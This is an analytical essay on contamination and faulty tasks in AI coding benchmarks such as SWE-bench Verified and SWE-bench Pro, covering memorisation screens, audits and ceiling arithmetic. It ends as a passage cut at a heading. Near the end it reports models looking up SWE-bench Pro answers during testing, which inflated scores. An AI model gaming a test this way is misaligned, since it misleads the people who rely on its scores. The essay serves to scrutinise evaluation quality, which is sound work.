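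The paper also argues that models have become overly adapted to the 12 projects in SWE-bench. The chart gives little support for this, because the models did no better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from the seven other projects. The small gap between SWE-bench Verified and the rest of SWE-bench is also weak evidence that models had memorised the Verified subset in particular, because OpenAI's reviewers had removed tasks with unclear descriptions from that subset, and a clear description makes it easier to name the right file.

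The last two rows are harder to compare with the others. RefactorBench's instructions average about 15 tokens, while the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified average about 450, so RefactorBench gives a model much less information. The paper acknowledges this problem. SWE-bench C# uses a different programming language.

Some bug reports contain a file path or a line of code that reveals the answer. When the team excluded those reports, o3 still scored 70% on the remaining SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47% on issues from other projects, so these hints do not explain the gap.

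In another experiment, the researchers deleted from a file every function that the gold patch changes, and asked eight models to write them again from the bug report and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in each model's version also appeared in the original. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. The pattern was much weaker for some OpenAI models. GPT-4.1's overlap was 8.3% on SWE-bench Verified, lower than its 11.5% on the C# tasks.

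The team also gave models only the lines just before a change and counted how often the models continued with exactly the same lines as the gold patch. Claude 4 Opus did this for at least one part of the patch in 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 12.1% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liang and colleagues treat these figures as direct evidence of memorisation. But they ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so they have no comparison set to show how often a good programmer would write the same lines by chance. Some of the increase could be because a stronger model should guess a short, conventional fix more often.

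None of these experiments measures how much memorisation raised a benchmark score. In a normal SWE-bench run, the model can search the code for the right file, so remembering the file's name saves it some work but may not change the result. The newest models in the study date from May 2025, and the figures may not apply to later ones.

### Changes in the 2026 system cards

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, due to appear in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He argues that those who run leaderboards should publish their checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Anthropic did much of this for SWE-bench in its April system card, although it was reporting on its own models and not running a leaderboard.

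Anthropic's next cards give less detail about memorisation. In June, Anthropic reported new SWE-bench scores, including 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified, but referred readers to the April card for its memorisation screening. The April card explains the method, but its results are for Mythos Preview's patches. The SWE-bench section of the June card does not give the share of tasks that the auditor flagged for Mythos 5, or a score without those tasks. A newer model with later training data could have memorised more or fewer answers than its predecessor.

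Anthropic also softened its description of SWE-bench Pro, from "no" public leakage of answers in April to "reduced" leakage in June. The June wording fits better with the signs of memorisation in the April card.

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on contamination. It also has no sections on SWE-bench Verified, BrowseComp or CharXiv, three of the benchmarks for which Anthropic published checks in April.

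Anthropic has replaced many of the older benchmarks with newer ones, which leaves less time for copies of the questions and answers to spread. But Anthropic says the 150 tasks in FrontierCode, one of the replacements, come from real pull requests in open-source projects. The original programmers' changes may therefore have been on GitHub, where a crawler could copy them, long before the benchmark existed.

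## What a memorisation flag does and does not show

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a short warning about memorised answers with their SWE-bench scores. Neither company gave readers enough information to correct its scores for memorisation. Earlier that month, Anthropic had published a fuller analysis for Claude Mythos Preview, which concluded that memorisation does not explain the model's lead. The analysis's support for that conclusion can be tested with some arithmetic.

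### Two warnings a week apart

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, it conceded that the model trailed Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6.

In a footnote about SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, Anthropic wrote that its "memorization screens flag a subset of problems in these SWE-bench evals". It added that without those problems, the new model's "margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds".

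"Holds" could mean that the 10.9-point lead on SWE-bench Pro did not change, or only that Opus 4.7 stayed ahead. Anthropic had used similar language for Mythos Preview, whose lead shrank by up to 3.5 points at the company's main cutoff. A 3.5-point loss would cut Opus 4.7's lead by about a third, to 7.4 points.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later and put an asterisk on the SWE-bench Pro row of its table, where GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%. In the Greek version of the page, OpenAI explains the asterisk with a sentence that translates as "Labs have noted evidence of memorisation in this evaluation", and the Albanian version is nearly the same. OpenAI does not name the labs. It presumably meant Anthropic's recent reports, although OpenAI itself had found partial leaks on SWE-bench Pro in February.

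The asterisk applies to every score in the row, including GPT-5.5's, but because a rival has the highest score, readers may think the asterisk is about the rival. In the main text of the announcement, OpenAI cites GPT-5.5's 58.6% as an improvement on its previous models and does not mention memorisation.

In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) point out that OpenAI left SWE-bench Pro out of the summary table at the top of the page. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark to the whole industry only two months before. They think OpenAI moved the row to the bottom because GPT-5.5 had scored lower than Opus 4.7. They may be right, but evidence of memorisation would also be a reason to make a benchmark less prominent.

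Neither company listed the flagged tasks or published scores without them. The blogger ddxgz complained about this within days in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, and added that OpenAI had not disclosed whether GPT-5.5 showed the same signs of memorisation. Without the missing figures, Opus 4.7's 5.7-point lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain but could still be genuine, so the blogger goes too far in concluding that it is not real.

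A rough calculation gives an idea of how much memorisation it would take to produce the lead. Suppose the two models are equally skilled and GPT-5.5 has memorised nothing. If the memorised tasks are of typical difficulty, Opus 4.7 must have memorised this share of the benchmark:

(64.3 − 58.6) / (100 − 58.6) ≈ 14%

That is about 100 of the 731 tasks. If Opus 4.7 had memorised only tasks that it would otherwise have failed, 42 would be enough. Either number is possible, since Anthropic removed 8–15% of each benchmark when it screened Mythos Preview and two older models. But GPT-5.5 has probably memorised some answers too, and then Opus 4.7 would need to have memorised even more. The companies also used different harnesses, which could have widened or narrowed the gap.

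OpenAI would have had to test Opus 4.7 itself or get the task results from Anthropic to work out a filtered score, because it could not calculate one from the totals on Anthropic's launch page. Anthropic had all the results it needed to publish filtered scores for its own two models.

Some other evidence suggests that Opus 4.7 improved on its predecessor. Cursor's chief executive reported on Anthropic's launch page that Opus 4.7 scored over 70% on Cursor's private programming benchmark, compared with 58% for Opus 4.6. That gain is about as large as the one on SWE-bench Pro, and the answers to a private benchmark are less likely to be in the training data. But Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and Kan and colleagues, whose firm uses both models in its daily work, considered Opus 4.7 only a small improvement.

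### Anthropic's re-scored results

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives much more detail than the footnote for Opus 4.7. These are the headline scores that memorisation might have inflated:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |

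Anthropic recalculated these scores at every cutoff for its auditor's memorisation estimates. A cutoff of 1 keeps every task, and lower cutoffs remove more, starting with those that look most clearly memorised.

At Anthropic's reference cutoff of 0.7, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the three benchmarks. Mythos Preview also stayed well ahead at the other cutoffs, though the results became erratic at the strictest ones, where fewer than about 30 tasks remained.

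Anthropic first writes that memorisation is "not a primary explanation" for the improvement, and later that memorisation "does not explain" it. The first claim is easier to defend, because the company's own chart suggests that memorisation explains part of Mythos Preview's lead. As the cutoff rises and flagged tasks return to the benchmark, Mythos Preview's score stays about the same while the older models' scores fall, so the older models must do worse on the flagged tasks than on the rest. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder flagged problems, which the older models could not solve by themselves.

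Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 may be much larger on flagged tasks than on unflagged ones. It solved about 65 more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a lead of 13.1 points. If the screen removed 50 tasks and the lead fell by the full 3.5 points, to 9.6, Mythos Preview would be ahead by about 43 tasks on the remaining 450. The other 22 would be among the 50 flagged tasks, where its lead would be about 45 points.

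One likely reason is that some SWE-bench tests, like the one for Django's `edit_only`, check for details missing from the bug report. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models that have seen a problem in training are more likely to pass such tests. Memorisation would help a model most on these tasks.

Some of the flagged tasks may instead be ones that Mythos Preview solved without memorised answers and the older models could not solve. A patch that passes is more likely to resemble the reference solution than one that fails. If only Mythos Preview can solve a hard task, only its patches are likely to resemble the reference solution closely enough to be flagged by mistake.

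### Dupree's simulation

K. M. Dupree simulated a screen of this kind in *anthropic-error*, a short program posted on GitHub under the name kmdupr33. The simulation supports the objection that a lead can remain after screening with an imperfect detector, even if the lead is entirely due to memorisation.

The program creates 500 imaginary tasks. A simulated Opus 4.6 has an 80% chance of solving each one, and each task gets a random memorisation score between 0.05 and 0.9. The simulated Mythos Preview starts with the same results and memorisation scores. Then, for each task that Opus 4.6 failed, Mythos Preview has a 50% chance of passing, as if it had memorised the answer. The memorisation score for that task rises by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, up to a maximum of 0.9. Mythos Preview scores about 90%, and its whole 10-point lead comes from memorised answers.

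The program then applies a memorisation cutoff and plots the scores. In Dupree's version, Mythos Preview keeps nearly all of its lead at any cutoff. But the program filters each model using only that model's own memorisation scores, while Anthropic removes a task for every model if any model's patch is flagged. The difference matters a great deal. The probabilities in the code give these average leads under the two rules:

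| Cutoff | Separate filters (Dupree) | One common set of tasks (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no tasks removed) | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |

Filtering each model's results separately is unfair to the older model, because it removes the tasks Mythos Preview memorised from that model's score but still counts Opus 4.6's failures on them. This would happen even with a perfect detector. If it flagged all 50 memorised tasks and nothing else, Mythos Preview would score 400 out of 450, or 88.9%, while Opus 4.6 would still score 400 out of 500, or 80%. If both models were scored on the same 450 unflagged tasks, each would score 400 and the 8.9-point lead would disappear.

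The caption to Anthropic's chart describes the rule awkwardly, which may have led Dupree to misread it. In the main text, Anthropic states clearly that it removes every problem flagged for any of the models.

Dupree's objection is still partly right after this correction. With a common set of tasks and a cutoff of 0.7, the simulated Mythos Preview leads by 4.5 points, although none of its lead is genuine. So a lead that remains after screening does not prove that a model has improved. The size of the fall is more informative.

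At that cutoff, Dupree's simulated detector catches 68% of the memorised tasks and wrongly flags 24% of the others. If Anthropic's auditor were equally accurate and memorisation explained all of Mythos Preview's actual lead, the lead would have fallen from 13.1 points to about 6 on SWE-bench Verified and from 24.4 to about 12 on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic reports a fall of no more than 3.5 points on either benchmark. Therefore, either the auditor is much worse than Dupree's detector at catching memorised answers, or much of the lead is genuine.

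Testing every cutoff does not settle which of these is true. It guards against choosing a cutoff that happens to give a convenient result, and it would expose a lead that came from memorisation if the auditor tended to score memorised patches higher, as it does in the simulation. But if a model rewrites a memorised solution in its own style, the auditor may score it as low as an original solution, and the task would be kept at almost any cutoff.

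Anthropic also gives a poor reason for calling its common set conservative, namely that it leaves out problems the older models may have memorised. Removing such problems can widen Mythos Preview's lead. If Anthropic dropped 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that both models had solved, the lead would rise from 13.1 points to 13.6, because the same number of extra successes would be divided by fewer tasks. The common set is fairer than Dupree's rule because Opus 4.6 no longer loses credit for failing tasks that Mythos Preview may have memorised.

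### How many memorised answers the auditor would have to miss

A formula can show what would have to be true for memorisation to explain the whole lead. Let *c* be the newer model's lead as a fraction, and suppose that it comes entirely from tasks that the newer model passes from memory and the older model fails. The screen removes a share *s* of those tasks and a share *f* of all the others. Then:

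remaining lead = *c*(1 − *s*) / [*c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the memorised tasks the screen missed, and the denominator is all the tasks left after screening, both as shares of the original benchmark. In Dupree's simulation, *c* is 0.10, *s* is 0.68 and *f* is 0.24, and the formula gives the remaining lead of 4.5 points.

For Mythos Preview, we know the lead before screening and the most that lead can have fallen at a cutoff of 0.7, so we can solve for *s*. On SWE-bench Verified, *c* is 0.131, and a 3.5-point fall leaves 0.096. If *f* is 8%, *s* is about 35%, so the auditor would have missed about two-thirds of the memorised tasks. It would have missed about three-quarters on SWE-bench Pro, where *c* is 0.244, and 56% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

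With these values, the screen removes 11–12% of each benchmark, within the 8–15% that Anthropic reports. The choice of 8% for *f* has little effect on the answer. If we instead assume that the screen removed from 8% to 15% of all the tasks, the share of memorised tasks it missed would be 62–67% on Verified and 73–79% on Pro.

Anthropic says the lead fell by *at most* 3.5 points, so the fall on a particular benchmark could be smaller. The auditor would then have to have missed even more.

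The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Opus 4.6 does not solve any tasks that Mythos Preview fails. If it solves some, Mythos Preview must have more memorised successes to produce the same lead, and the auditor must have missed a slightly larger share of them.
- Each model either solves a task or does not. In fact, Anthropic averaged five attempts, so a model can get part of the credit for a task.
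- The screen wrongly flags the same share of every kind of task that Mythos Preview did not pass from memory. If false alarms were concentrated on tasks that both models solve, removing them would push the lead up and hide some of the effect of memorisation. If they were concentrated on hard tasks that only Mythos Preview solves, they would make memorisation look more important than it was.

The auditor is unlikely to have missed three-quarters of the memorised tasks on SWE-bench Pro. Mythos Preview's lead there is equivalent to about 178 tasks, so for memorisation to explain all of it, the auditor would have to have missed about 134 memorised answers. The reference solutions are long, so a model that copied one from memory would leave plenty of matching text, and Anthropic set the cutoff to catch as many cases as possible.

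A miss rate of two-thirds is more plausible on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-bench Pro, because Verified's fixes are very short and the auditor can easily miss memorised ones. Verified's projects are also older and better known, so a model is more likely to have seen them many times in training. The screening results are therefore better evidence of a genuine lead on Pro than on Verified.

### If memorisation explains only part of the lead

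The whole lead need not be either genuine or memorised. Let *m* be the part of the lead that comes from memorised answers and *R* the lead that remains after screening. If the screen removes a share *f* of all the tasks that Mythos Preview did not pass from memory, including the ones it won by skill, then:

*m* = (*c* − *R*)(1 − *f*) / [(*s* − *f*)(1 − *R*)]

With *f* at 8% and a 3.5-point fall, this gives the following estimates of how much of Mythos Preview's lead came from memorisation:

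| Share of memorised tasks the auditor catches | SWE-bench Verified (lead of 13.1 points) | SWE-bench Pro (lead of 24.4 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 80% | 4.9 points | 5.7 points |
| 50% | 8.5 points | 9.7 points |
| 35% | About 13 points (the whole lead) | 15.1 points |

Even if the auditor catches only half of the memorised tasks, Mythos Preview has a genuine lead of 4.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 14.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. But memorisation would then explain most of its measured lead on Verified, which would contradict both versions of Anthropic's conclusion for that benchmark. Anthropic has not published the auditor's error rate, so we cannot use the fall after screening to determine which row of the table is right.

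Anthropic could estimate the error rate by training a model on the answers to a random selection of tasks, running it on the benchmark, and counting how many of the planted answers the auditor catches. This would be better than having no estimate, though the result might not apply perfectly to Mythos Preview, because most answers would have entered its training data by accident and perhaps in several forms.

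Anthropic also says its conclusion fits the model's gains on internal benchmarks that are absent from any training data. Such benchmarks are useful because they do not depend on the auditor. But Anthropic does not name them or give their scores in its discussion of memorisation, so readers cannot compare those gains with the model's gains on SWE-bench. Kan and colleagues, who are sceptical of benchmarks in general, still think an improvement of more than 10 points on SWE-bench Verified is meaningful, because many people had assumed the benchmark was nearly exhausted.

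### Unflagged tasks are not necessarily clean

Tasks left after screening for memorisation may still have memorised answers, which people often overlook when they read memorisation warnings. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has memorised 73 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An auditor catches half of them and wrongly flags 8% of the other 658. The auditor has then flagged about 89 tasks, and about 37 of the 642 unflagged tasks are memorised.

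Some help from training data is hard for any screen to find. One source is *soft contamination*, which is training material that closely resembles a benchmark task in content but not in wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) argues that AI companies make good-faith efforts to remove near-identical copies of test questions, but that softer forms are extremely hard to detect. The resemblance can arise without any leak, for example when two programmers meet the same kind of bug in different projects and fix it in similar ways.

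A model trained on one of these fixes might solve the other without copying a line of the gold patch. Whether that should count against its score depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants help with common bugs may not care that the model was trained on similar ones. But people also use benchmark scores to judge how well a model handles unfamiliar problems, and a score boosted by near-copies is misleading for that purpose.

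Companies can also prepare for a benchmark without using any of its questions. Kan and colleagues report that in 2025 Google had a budget of at least $100 million for science and mathematics questions in the style of Humanity's Last Exam. They connect this spending to Gemini 3 Pro's large improvement on the exam. A screen for memorised answers would probably not flag the model, because it would have learned from different questions. It may also have learned a good deal of real science from them.

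The absence of a warning is even weaker evidence, because the company may not have looked for memorised answers, or may have looked and not published what it found.

In OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5, SWE-bench Pro is the only row with a warning about memorisation. BrowseComp has no warning, although Anthropic had already warned of leaked answers, and neither does Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose reference solutions are public. OpenAI may have had no evidence of memorisation on those two benchmarks, but the lack of a warning does not show that GPT-5.5 had never seen the answers.

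Anthropic screened its models and disclosed signs of memorisation. A company that does not screen its models can publish a table of scores without caveats, and those scores may look more trustworthy as a result, which gives companies an incentive not to screen.

### A flag does not prove cheating

Dupree's program labels the memorisation scores "cheating probs", but cheating and memorisation are different. The auditor does not determine how a solution got into the training data, or whether the model could have solved the problem without it.

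Many flags may be wrong. In the invented example above, the auditor flags 89 tasks, but the model has memorised only 37 of them. The auditor is right about 92% of the tasks that the model has not memorised, but there are nine times as many of these as memorised ones, so the 8% it gets wrong make up more than half of the flags.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how much text matches. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* defines verbatim memorisation as generating long sequences that exactly match the training data. Its example is The New York Times's 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the newspaper submitted a 127-page exhibit showing that GPT-4 could reproduce substantial parts of articles when given their opening sentences. Two journalists would almost never write the same several paragraphs by chance, whereas two programmers may well write the same two-line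 fix, as with `kernS`.

Even a correct flag does not show that the model passed only because of its memory. If Anthropic removes the task that Mythos Preview had solved before it seemed to recall the gold patch, the score loses a success that the model may have achieved without recall. A filtered score can therefore be too low for some models, though the unfiltered score can be too high.

Cheating usually implies that someone meant to break the rules. A developer could train on a benchmark's answers deliberately, but SWE-bench solutions are in public code that developers have other reasons to train on. An auditor would see the same matching lines in both cases, so the match does not show whether the developer intended to cheat.

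A flag is still a good reason to examine a task more closely. An investigator could read the model's reasoning, check whether the hidden tests require details that the bug report leaves out, and rewrite the task so that the old answer no longer works. A company could do this by hand for a few dozen flagged tasks per benchmark and publish the results without revealing its training data.

### A lower score on a harder benchmark does not prove leakage

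Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified but only 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro. Memorised answers may explain part of the 27-point difference, since contamination is probably worse on Verified. But the tasks on SWE-bench Pro are also much larger, and a model that had memorised nothing would probably do worse on them too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken, so some may be impossible to solve fairly.

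The cause of a lower score on a new benchmark is also often unclear, because the benchmark's makers try to fix several faults at once. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, complains that models have already seen the solutions to SWE-bench tasks and that most of the tasks are too small. If a model does worse on a new benchmark with fresh, larger tasks, either change could be the cause.

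Comparing two models can also be misleading. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is larger on SWE-bench Pro (24.4 points) than on Verified (13.1 points). Opus 4.6 had already solved most of the Verified tasks, so Mythos Preview had less room to improve there. Its larger lead on Pro, where contamination is probably less common, is therefore only weak evidence against memorisation.

The order reverses if we instead measure the lead by how much the failure rate fell. Mythos Preview failed 68% fewer tasks than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, 52% fewer on Pro and 43% fewer on Multilingual. We would expect this order if memorisation helped most on Verified, but we might also expect it if the Verified tasks that Opus 4.6 failed were only slightly beyond its ability. Neither measure can separate memorisation from difficulty.

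A better test varies the chance of memorisation while keeping the difficulty as similar as possible. Anthropic did this with its rewritten CharXiv questions, and Liang and colleagues came close by comparing older and newer bug reports. A drop in score on such a test is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a drop between two benchmarks that differ in size, subject and quality.

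## Faulty tasks and scores that seem too high

Memorised answers help most on tasks whose hidden tests check for something that the description leaves out. One such task in SWE-bench Verified, pylint-4551, comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user reported that pyreverse, a companion program that draws diagrams of code, ignored type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The programmer who fixed this added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by that name, which the bug report never mentions. If a model fixes the diagrams using a function with a different name, the tests stop with an import error and the model gets no credit. A model that has memorised the original code can reproduce the name.

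In sympy-18199, the tests cover work that nobody asked the model to do. The function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*, but according to the bug report, it can miss zero. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` does not return 0, even though 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fix the missing zero correctly but fail the tests for the other two issues.

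### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had known about this problem since 2024, when it helped make SWE-bench Verified. It gave the example of a task from the original SWE-bench whose test requires a warning in the exact words the programmers had settled on in a discussion that the model cannot see. The human reviewers were supposed to remove such tasks but missed many.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Around 49 have tests that require particular details of the code, as in pylint-4551, and 26 have tests for extra features, as in sympy-18199. The other seven have assorted faults.

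OpenAI chose tasks that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, still well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025. They checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 of those 40 invalid, and extrapolated from that result.

Brand and Denain tried to judge strictly, to get an upper limit. They rejected one task because its description mentions negative hours while its tests also cover negative minutes. OpenAI may have found more faults because more people checked each task. Engineers also disagree about what a competent programmer should infer from the surrounding code, so the figure of 82 is not exact.

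### Scores above the ceiling

A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks and passed everything else would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. When OpenAI published its audit, the highest score was below that, at 80.9%. Two months later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview.

With *N* tasks, of which *F* are faulty, a model with score *S* must have passed at least this many faulty tasks:

minimum = *S* × *N* − (*N* − *F*)

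For Mythos Preview, this is 469.5 − 418, or about 51 of the 82. (The half task arises because Anthropic averaged several attempts.) The minimum assumes that the model passed every sound task, so the true number is probably higher. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page from a company that sells programming tools, lists developers' own scores for other models:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Faulty tasks passed, at least |
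|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 57 |

A score below the ceiling can also include passes on faulty tasks. The formula gives a minimum of zero such passes for GPT-5.2, but OpenAI found that the model had solved 31 tasks that the company judged almost impossible.

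The ceiling would be higher if someone had repaired some of the 82 tasks before Anthropic ran the test. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench's developers have fixed many task problems over time. But they would have to have repaired at least 51 of the 82 to raise the ceiling to Mythos Preview's score.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post withdrawing it to July 8, 2026.

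For this audit, an automated filter examined the descriptions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then had these reviewed twice. In the first review, AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex inspected each project's code, ran the tests and looked at how models had failed. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The engineers formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis but could use it afterwards, so the two reviews were not fully independent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

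OpenAI sorts the faults into four groups: tests that are too strict, tests that check too little, descriptions that omit a requirement, and misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading description from the OpenLibrary project, where the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two.

The last group matters for the ceiling, because a test that checks too little makes a task easier to pass. The agent-assisted review put about 30 tasks in this group, and the engineers put about 69 there. The highest score in OpenAI's post is 80.3%, which is what Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5 and equals 587 tasks. The calculation gives different results depending on which tasks count as impossible:

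| Tasks treated as impossible | Ceiling | Passed by a model at 80.3%, at least |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 from the agent-assisted review | 72.6% | 56 |
| All 249 from the engineers | 65.9% | 105 |
| 170 from the agent-assisted review, without the lenient tests | 76.7% | 26 |
| 180 from the engineers, without the lenient tests | 75.4% | 36 |

The last two rows are fairer, and they nearly agree. Most of the difference between the reviews comes from lenient tests, which the engineers reported more often. Some tasks have several faults, so a few of the tasks left out may also be too strict in other ways.

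On the fairer count, to reach its score Mythos 5 needed to pass only 15–20% of the tasks that looked impossible. Later scores are harder to explain. Morph lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%, and if Anthropic ran the original 731 tasks, the model passed more than half of those that looked impossible.

### How a model can pass a faulty task

Memorisation explains some of these passes, such as GPT-5.2's on the Django task that required `edit_only`, but a model can also pass a faulty task through skill.

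OpenAI describes the faulty Verified tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some of them may be solvable. It selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, which means o3 may have solved some of them several times in its 64 runs. A stronger model could solve them more often. On sympy-18199, for example, the tests check that `nthroot_mod` handles composite moduli (divisors that are not prime), a feature the task description doesn't request. A thorough programmer might notice that the feature is missing and add it anyway.

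A model might also guess a hidden name from a project's conventions. In the pylint test, the line that imports `get_annotation` also imports `get_visibility`, so the name at least follows a pattern. OpenAI accepts that some models might guess the name, but they would still have to put the function in the right file and make it return what the tests expect.

Thoroughness alone cannot explain Mythos Preview's score. Even if the model passed all 33 faulty tasks that do not have overly strict tests, it must also have passed at least 18 of the 49 that do, by guessing or remembering the required details. A score above the 83.6% ceiling therefore depends partly on something other than following the task description. This does not prove that the model memorised anything, because it could have guessed correctly if many of the details follow conventions.

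A developer could distinguish memory from skill by adding the missing requirements to the descriptions and running the tasks again. Supplying the name `get_annotation` would let a model pass if it had been failing only because of the name, but would help little if the model already remembered it. The results would also show how much of one model's lead over another comes from faulty tasks.

Guessing is a weaker explanation on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's agents had the project's code, and OpenAI used them partly to separate ambiguities that nearby code could resolve from requirements that a model could not infer. But models can also look up the Pro answers during the test, and when Cursor restricted this, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from above every ceiling in the table (87.1%) to below the two fairer ones (73.0%). This suggests that looking up the answers accounts for many of the passes on broken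 tasks. Even so, 73.0% is 534 tasks, or about 95% of the tasks that were possible by the fairer counts, so Opus 4.8 probably still passed some of the broken ones by guessing, remembering or working hard.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

Lenient tests raise scores without any memorisation. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. In one task, the model must change the forum software NodeBB so that people can register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so neither checks this feature.

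The same post describes a task from a program called flipt in which the tests require a bug. The original programmer had made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so "is not one of" should return "true", but the test expects "false". A model that passes has either made the same mistake as the programmer or obtained the original code.

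Datacurve, DeepSWE's maker, tried to measure both kinds of error. It took 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether every patch really worked. According to VentureBeat, the tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If a share *c* of a model's patches is correct, its expected score is:

score = 0.76*c* + 0.085(1 − *c*)

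A model that is right 60% of the time would score 49%. The errors raise the scores of models that are right less than about 26% of the time and lower the scores of better models. Leading models should therefore lose more from strict tests than they gain from lenient ones.

Even a perfect model would score only 76% under this formula, which is close to the fairer ceilings from OpenAI's audit. The agreement may be partly luck, because 30 tasks are a small sample and the judge could make mistakes. But both estimates raise the question of how models could score 80% or 90%.

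SWE-bench Verified also has lenient tests. Brand and Denain cite research in which models' patches passed the benchmark's tests but broke other parts of the program. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss this kind of damage.

### OpenAI's interest and the makers' replies

OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, and a Claude model was ahead each time OpenAI criticised one. In February, Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified by 80.9% to 80.0%. The July audit came out in the same week as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, almost 16 points behind Mythos 5. OpenAI also chose the method and used its own product for much of the second review.

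There are good reasons to believe the main findings anyway. OpenAI was criticising one benchmark it had helped to make and another it had recommended, which was embarrassing. Anyone can look up pylint-4551 and see that the description lacks the function's name. Others had found similar faults. A commenter on the forum post, who audited all of SWE-bench Pro, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable and said the benchmark's makers never answered a report about it. OpenAI's interest matters more for the exact count, which depends on judgement, and for the decision to drop the benchmark. OpenAI did not show that the faults had put its own models at a disadvantage to Claude.

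In OpenAI's post, the makers of SWE-bench Verified concede that faults remained despite their "best efforts". According to the SWE-bench website, annotators checked that each task is solvable and has a clear description and correct tests.

Scale AI had tried to prevent hidden requirements in SWE-bench Pro. Its page *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that people wrote a list of requirements for each task, including function names where necessary, and checked that the tests were relevant and reliable. The page contains no response to OpenAI's audit. According to the forum post, these lists often go too far and include details of the original fix that no test checks.

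Scale AI released a corrected version on September 22, 2026, according to Morph. SWE-bench Pro V2 has 642 public tasks instead of 731. Models work offline and their solutions are graded in a fresh environment, which should stop them from looking up answers on the web. Scale AI reports that the reference solutions pass all 642 tasks. This shows that the tests run properly, but not that they are fair, because the reference solutions always have the function names that the tests expect. The new version has only 89 fewer tasks, while OpenAI judged at least 200 to be broken. More than 100 of those tasks must therefore remain, and Scale AI either repaired them, disagreed with OpenAI about them, or left them as they were.

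### Errors in OSWorld

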